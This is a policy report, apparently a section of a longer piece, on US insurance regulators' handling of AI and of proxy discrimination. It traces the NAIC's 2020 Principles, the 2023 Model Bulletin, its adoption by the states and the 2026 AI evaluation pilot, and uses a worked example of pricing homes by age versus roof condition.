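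The Casualty Actuarial Society compared several of these definitions and concluded that the NAIC's text does not require intent. The American Academy of Actuaries similarly noted that the Principles ask AI actors to avoid "unintended consequences." This reading is reasonable, but those words come in the sentence after the one on proxy discrimination, and the NAIC never said they were meant to explain it.

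### Old homes and bad roofs

CEJ's main real example concerned home insurance in the 1990s. Fair housing groups challenged insurers for using the age and value of homes in underwriting, arguing that both stood in for race because past discrimination had left minority neighborhoods with older and cheaper housing. According to CEJ, insurers realized this was true and switched to better measures, such as roof condition. Shapo disputed part of this account at the 2021 NCOIL meeting, saying that the insurers had settled lawsuits but had not necessarily concluded that their factors tracked race better than risk.

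In an invented example, two groups, A and B, own 1,000 homes each. A home with a bad roof has an expected loss of $1,000 a year, and one with a good roof has an expected loss of $500. Group A has 800 old homes, 40% of which have bad roofs, and 200 new ones. Group B has 200 old homes, 90% of which have bad roofs, and 800 new ones. In both groups, 20% of the new homes have bad roofs.

Suppose the insurer knows only the age of each home. Half of the old homes have bad roofs, so the average cost is $750 for an old home and $600 for a new one. The insurer charges those amounts, leaving aside expenses and profit. Group A pays $720 on average and group B pays $630, a gap of $90.

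The insurer then inspects the roofs and charges $1,000 for a bad roof and $500 for a good one. Group A has 360 bad roofs and group B has 340, so the average prices become $680 and $670. The gap falls from $90 to $10, and the insurer still collects $1.35 million in total. Group A had been overcharged under the age-based prices because its old homes were in better condition than group B's.

| Approach | The $80 that roof data removes | The $10 that remains |
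|---|---|---|
| NCOIL | Proxy discrimination only if the insurer chose age in order to discriminate | Not proxy discrimination without that purpose |
| APCIA | Same; otherwise a possible disparate impact | A cost-based difference |
| CEJ, main 2021 definition | Proxy discrimination, because it is unnecessary | Disparate impact |
| NAIC text, as the Casualty Actuarial Society reads it | Possibly proxy discrimination, even without intent | Probably acceptable as risk-based |
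| Usual disparate impact test | Disparate impact, because a better alternative exists | No disparate impact unless another alternative exists |

CEJ uses "disparate impact" to mean the $10 of the gap that remains after accurate pricing, whereas under the usual legal test it means the $80 that the insurer could have avoided. Because the term has these two meanings, the insurers' request for a definition seems reasonable, even if some of them also hoped for a narrow one.

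The NAIC entry is the least certain. An insurer could argue that its age-based prices fit the "risk-based foundation of insurance," since old homes cost more on average. A regulator could answer that roof condition is a better measure of risk. The regulator's argument seems stronger if roof data are cheap to collect, but the Principles do not specify how much an insurer should spend to find a better factor.

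The example also exposes a problem with CEJ's proposed statistical test. CEJ would have insurers include race when they fit a model and leave it out when they set prices. Under the test, a factor is a proxy if it loses its predictive power once race is in the model. In the invented data, a home's age passes, because old homes cost more than new ones within each group, by $100 in group A and $350 in group B. Adding group membership to the model raises the estimated extra cost of an old home from $150 to $225. If the insurer charged that difference, the gap between the groups would grow from $90 to $135, and closing it would require information about roofs.

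For the same reason, the $80 would not count as proxy discrimination under Schwarcz's definition. It also would not count under an alternative that CEJ offered in 2021, which covers factors that get much of their predictive power from their correlation with a protected class. Home age predicts losses here because it predicts bad roofs.

### The 2007 study of credit scores

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran a test like CEJ's on real data for its 2007 report to Congress, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*. Using the scores in car insurance raised the predicted cost of claims by an average of 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics. When the FTC controlled for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. The proxy effect therefore accounted for only about 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points, and the FTC concluded that the scores had "little effect" as a proxy.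 It also tried unsuccessfully to build a score that predicted risk equally well but with smaller racial differences.

The credit bureaus' association quoted the "little effect" finding in its July 2020 letter to the NAIC and called the results "easily transferable," but it did not mention the 10% increase. Under the terms CEJ later used, most of that increase would count as disparate impact and a small part as proxy discrimination.

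In 2021, CEJ told the NAIC that Missouri's insurance department had found the share of minority residents to be the best single predictor of a ZIP code's average credit-based insurance score. This does not contradict the FTC's study, because a score can correlate strongly with race and still predict claims among people of the same race. CEJ's better argument is that predicting losses is not enough to justify using a factor. The law forbids insurers to use race even where it predicts losses, and CEJ thinks policymakers may need to treat some other factors the same way if they perpetuate the effects of past discrimination. The FTC's study cannot show whether policymakers should do so, and its data are now too old to be of much use in judging current scoring models.

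### Still without a definition

Schwarcz told the NAIC's race committee in December 2021 that the association had not meaningfully defined proxy discrimination. It still had no definition at its summer meeting in 2024, when its general counsel, Kay Noonan, said that consensus on the terms would be "essential" if regulators wanted to write further guidance. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators debate need for proxy discrimination protections in insurance* reports an example that APCIA's Robert Gordon gave the committee. An insurer that uses drivers' age to charge Hispanic customers more commits proxy discrimination, he said, but one that uses age because it predicts accidents does not, even if Hispanic drivers in California pay more as a result.

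Ommen asked why regulators needed the term if the real question was whether they objected to disparate impact. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor and NAIC consumer representative, replied that disparate impact analysis already protected banking and credit customers, and asked why it should not protect insurance customers too. Ommen had a point about the term, because regulators could decide whether an insurer must replace home age with roof condition without first agreeing on what to call the $80.

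## From the Principles to the Model Bulletin and AI examinations, 2021 to 2026

By 2022 the NAIC's Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee was in charge of its work on AI. The committee's Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group took over from the group that had written the Principles. It also surveyed insurers about their use of AI. *State insurance regulators grapple with how and whether to regulate AI* (Hilton, 2023) reports that, in home insurance results regulators released in August 2023, 70% of responding companies said they "currently use, plan to use, or plan to explore using" AI. Because that figure includes companies that were only considering AI, it is better evidence of interest than of use.

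### Why a bulletin and not a law

At the NAIC's fall meeting in 2022, Kathleen Birrane, Maryland's commissioner and chair of the H Committee, announced that the year's forum on algorithmic bias would lead to a model bulletin, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary. She explained the choice at a meeting the following August, recorded in the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2023). Regulators had concluded that state laws already applied to the decisions insurers make with AI, but insurers had not been told how regulators would apply those laws or what evidence they would want to see.

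Twenty-two states took part in the drafting. They decided to set general standards and focus on governance, meaning how a company manages and checks its AI. They thought insurers should validate their models but recognized that validation sometimes has practical limits.

A bulletin is also much faster to issue than a model law is to enact, because a commissioner can issue one without the legislature. Alaska issued its bulletin on February 1, 2024, less than two months after the NAIC adopted the template (NAIC, 2026). However, a bulletin can only explain existing legal duties.

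### What became of the five principles

The NAIC's full membership adopted the Model Bulletin on December 4, 2023. In it, the NAIC (2023) called the 2020 Principles "an appropriate source of guidance" for insurers and wrote that they "underlie the expectations set forth in this bulletin."

Above all, the regulators expect every licensed insurer to have a written program for the responsible use of AI, which they named an *AIS Program*. It should cover everything from product design to fraud detection, and each AI system from development to retirement, whether the insurer built the system or bought it.

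| Principle | Matching expectation in the Model Bulletin | What did not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and ethical | Controls against inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory decisions; encouragement to test for errors and bias | The pursuit of beneficial outcomes; the term "proxy discrimination" |
| Accountable | Senior managers who run the program and answer to the board; retention of data and records | Direct responsibility for vendors; an explicit duty to remediate harm |
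| Compliant | Five model laws as the legal basis | Little |
| Transparent | Notice to consumers that AI is in use, with "appropriate levels of information" | A way for consumers to seek recourse |
| Secure, safe and robust | Validation, retesting and protection of private data | Little |

The hypothetical auto insurer with a vendor's telematics model would first assess how much risk the model poses to customers. Relevant factors include the kind of decision, the possible financial harm, how much people take part in the final decision, how well the insurer can explain the result, and how much it relies on outside suppliers. A model that sets every customer's premium automatically would need strong controls, far more than a chatbot that gives out office hours.

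A senior manager would be in charge of the program and accountable to the board or one of its committees. An earlier draft had called for the board itself to adopt the program, but the regulators dropped this.

The insurer should also keep testing the model after launch, for example by comparing its performance on new data with its performance during development. One purpose is to catch *model drift*, the decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change from those in its training data. For instance, if more people start working from home, mileage and braking may no longer predict accidents in the same way.

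At least on paper, the bulletin places less direct responsibility on vendors than the 2020 Principles did. The Principles named data providers among the AI actors, with responsibilities of their own. The bulletin is addressed only to licensed insurers, who should investigate their vendors and, "where appropriate and available," obtain contracts that give them audit rights and require the vendors to cooperate with regulators. Vendors therefore take on these duties only if they agree to them. The July 2023 draft had gone further and called for contracts requiring vendors to keep their own AIS Programs.

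The bulletin says insurers should notify customers that they use AI. Regulators added this after July, and it is one of the few changes that made the bulletin stricter. But the phrase "appropriate levels of information" is vague, and the bulletin has no clear equivalent of the explanations and recourse in the Principles.

Examiners gained the most from the bulletin. The Principles said that AI actors should be able to produce their data but did not specify what a regulator would ask for, which the bulletin covers in several pages. An examiner looking into the telematics model could request the written program, an inventory of the insurer's predictive models, information on the source and quality of the driving data, the validation results, the vendor's contract, and the checks the insurer made before signing it. The insurer can expect these requests whether or not it has an AIS Program.

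### Where the bulletin gets its force

The Principles listed areas of law that AI actors should comply with but did not rely on any statute for their authority. The bulletin relies on five NAIC model laws, and each state fills in the citations to its own versions of those laws.

Two of them cover unfair trade practices and the unfair handling of claims. A third governs property and casualty insurance rates, whatever method an insurer used to set them. A fourth requires insurers to report each year on their corporate governance, which, according to the bulletin, includes the governance of AI. The last sets out how regulators investigate insurers' conduct in the market.

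If the telematics model produced unfairly discriminatory premiums, a commissioner would act under the rating law, as in 2020. Under the bulletin, the insurer should also expect the commissioner to ask how it tried to prevent this. Failing to write an AIS Program is not clearly a violation itself, since the NAIC accepted that insurers may demonstrate compliance in other ways and wrote that it did not aim to prescribe specific practices. But an insurer with no records would probably struggle to show that its model was lawful.

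The reliance on statutes also limits what counts as harm. The bulletin is meant to reduce the risk of an "Adverse Consumer Outcome," which the regulators defined as a decision that hurts a consumer and violates standards they already enforce. The definition excludes lawful decisions that hurt consumers. The 2020 Principles were broader because they called on AI actors to avoid harmful consequences in general.

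### From "proxy discrimination" to "bias"

The term "proxy discrimination" does not appear in the July 2023 draft, the marked-up October revision (NAIC, 2023), or the final bulletin.

The July draft used the term "unfair bias" instead, and defined bias as differential treatment that favors or disfavors a person, group or attribute. That definition covers most insurance pricing, including discounts for safe drivers. The regulators removed the definition and replaced several references to unfair bias with terms from existing law, but left the word "bias" in five other places.

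*Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* (Hilton, 2023) reports that NAMIC objected to the bulletin's five references to "bias" at the H Committee's last meeting on the text. NAMIC's representative, Lindsey Klarkowski, said the word created a standard "not tethered to the bulletin's governing laws." Birnbaum of CEJ suggested changing it to "unfair discrimination" each time. Ommen, the Iowa commissioner, would have preferred to delete it, "because we don't really have agreement on what it is." The committee kept all five references and sent the text on for adoption, with Iowa abstaining.

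Insurers should therefore analyze and minimize something the regulators have not defined, much as they were supposed to avoid proxy discrimination in 2020 without a definition of it. The term "proxy discrimination" carries over only through the bulletin's reference to the Principles.

The final text also dropped "benchmarking against alternative models," which the July draft had listed among the ways to oversee a model. This deletion may matter more than the choice of term. Insurers can still make such comparisons, but the bulletin no longer suggests them. An insurer that prices homes by their age, for example, might find that pricing by roof condition would predict losses better and overcharge fewer people.

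### Whether the bulletin added anything

Kochenburger, the consumer representative, had called the Principles "a far-reaching and frankly, exciting document." In August 2023 Kochenburger told the H Committee that the draft bulletin did very little except describe and expand on them. Its instruction that insurers obey state law was nothing new. The draft did not require testing, and it only "encouraged" a written program, which Kochenburger thought should be a minimum standard. Kochenburger also considered the draft a step back on proxy discrimination.

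Other consumer advocates criticized a sentence in the draft that said the lack of reliable demographic data made it "challenging" to test AI systems directly for compliance. Brendan Bridgeland of the Center for Insurance Research said the sentence undermined regulators' authority because it implied that they would be unable to deal with the problem in the future.

By October the regulators had deleted that sentence and changed "encouraged" to "expected" for the written program. They still merely encouraged testing for unfair discrimination.

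Dave Snyder of APCIA answered Kochenburger for the industry. He thought the overall approach was correct, and said that the bulletin's terms should follow standards enacted by legislatures, which regulators should not modify with their own terminology. On that view, the bulletin was right to leave out proxy discrimination, because few legislatures had defined it. Birrane's reason for choosing a bulletin also supports leaving it out, since a document that interprets existing law is a poor place to introduce a new prohibition.

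Birnbaum argued that governance was necessary but not sufficient, and compared AI regulation with solvency regulation. Solvency regulators look beyond an insurer's procedures and use risk-based capital, a standard measure of whether the insurer holds enough money for its risks, which lets them compare hundreds of companies quickly. Birnbaum wanted a similar standard test for discrimination, with thresholds and mandatory reporting, and noted that such testing had existed in housing, employment and credit for decades.

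Dave Sandberg of the American Academy of Actuaries drew on a different part of solvency regulation, the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, in which an insurer documents how it manages its own risks. He said such documents were a foundation for productive conversations and that agreeing on metrics would take a long time. Wanchin Chou, a Connecticut regulator, pointed out that many companies treated the assessment as a compliance exercise.

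Kochenburger was right about fairness but understated the value of the rest of the bulletin. Unlike the Principles, it includes a written program, named managers and a list of documents, which give an examiner much more to check. Birnbaum's proposal would have done more for consumers, but regulators were unlikely to agree on a number for "bias" when they could not agree on what the word meant.

### Adoption by the states

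By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, fewer than half of the NAIC's 56 member jurisdictions, according to the NAIC's list. Twenty-one adopted it in 2024 and four in 2025. Iowa adopted it despite having abstained in committee. The NAIC does not list North Dakota, whose insurance department supplied the first draft of the Principles, as having adopted it.

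The NAIC lists four more states with their own rules or guidance: California, Colorado, New York and Texas. Colorado's is a regulation, so it is binding in its own right, unlike the Principles or the bulletin. California was still gathering information in November 2026, when its insurance department asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

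### The examination tool

The Big Data and AI group next wrote a standard set of questions for examiners. Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups criticized the questions heavily, but regulators went ahead with a pilot. Twelve states had been taking part since March 2026, according to the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Florida and Louisiana were among them, although neither had adopted the bulletin. Some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire.

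The regulators now call the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. It has four parts, all optional:

- Exhibit A asks how many AI systems and models an insurer uses, and for what.
- Exhibit B covers its AIS Program.
- Exhibit C covers its high-risk models.
- Exhibit D covers the data behind the models, including any on ethnicity or race.

The 2020 Principles called for monitoring, "human or otherwise." The August 2026 version of Exhibit B turns that general phrase into specific questions an insurer has to answer. It asks whether a person is involved in decisions that affect consumers, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. After feedback from the pilot, the drafters added a question about how the company makes sure it can explain what its models recommend or decide, according to a summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation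 Supplement*.

The supplement also touches on what counts as AI, a question already in dispute in 2020, when APCIA cautioned that not every pricing model does. The August version treats generalized linear models as a form of machine learning that needs effective governance. These are statistical formulas that can estimate, for example, how a driver's age relates to the chance of an accident. Exhibit A counts them separately so a regulator can decide to ask no further questions about an insurer that uses nothing more advanced. In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC was broadening the pilot's scope.

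The pilot findings that the NAIC has reported are mostly about the questionnaire. Companies and states found some definitions unclear, and the drafters tightened them, particularly the threshold at which a system is important enough to report. There are no figures yet on how well insurers govern their AI.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, gave the group a less formal impression in August 2026. He said companies' most consistent answer about governance was that a human was "in the loop." When Ommen asked whether written procedures were starting to appear, Imsirovic said that most of the information came through conversation and that there was not much documentation. This is weak evidence because AM Best does not collect such data systematically, but it is not encouraging almost three years after regulators called for written programs. Imsirovic suggested asking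 companies for an example of a person changing a result or stopping the process. That would test the accountability principle better than a policy document would.

The supplement has the same uncertain status as the texts before it. Its questions about an AIS Program are not meant to create new requirements for one. *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, nevertheless advised insurers to treat a pilot request as "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could influence later examinations. The NAIC's schedule called for a seventh version to be ready for adoption at its fall meeting in November 2026.

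### Vendors, a model law and federal preemption

The bulletin left insurers responsible for vendors they may not be able to control. At the August 2023 meeting, trade groups said that smaller insurers in particular would struggle to win the contract terms that regulators wanted. Pennsylvania's commissioner, Michael Humphreys, had heard the same from companies and wondered about licensing vendors as states license rating organizations. Imsirovic added in 2026 that a vendor's update can change how a system behaves without the insurer doing anything, and that if many insurers depend on the same vendor, one fault can affect all of them.

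The NAIC has since worked on a Third Party Registration Framework, and the supplement's definition of a third party comes partly from that framework. Registration would give regulators a direct relationship with the companies that supply data and models. The Principles addressed these companies but could not bind them.

A model law would go further. On May 12, 2025, the Big Data and AI group asked for comments on whether to develop one, and it spent most of its August meeting hearing responses, according to Mondaq. The NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025) records that in September the group discussed next steps and heard about an AI model act proposed by NCOIL, the legislators' association. The group's August 2026 meeting was about the supplement and AI governance, and the minutes do not mention a model law.

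The NAIC does not appear to have revised the Principles. The Model Bulletin refers to them as adopted in 2020, and the NAIC's later work has taken the form of new documents. The OECD, by contrast, amended its principles in 2024.

Congress could still override some of what the states have done. In March 2026 the NAIC published an issue brief against federal preemption of state AI oversight, according to 360factors, a compliance software company. The association defended the McCarran-Ferguson Act, under which a federal statute generally does not displace state insurance law unless it specifically relates to insurance. A general federal ban on state AI rules might therefore not apply to insurance rules, though Congress could write it to include them. Such a ban would be more likely to affect Colorado's regulation than the statutes underlying the bulletin. A state that lost its AI rules could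 probably still challenge an unlawful price under its ordinary rating law.
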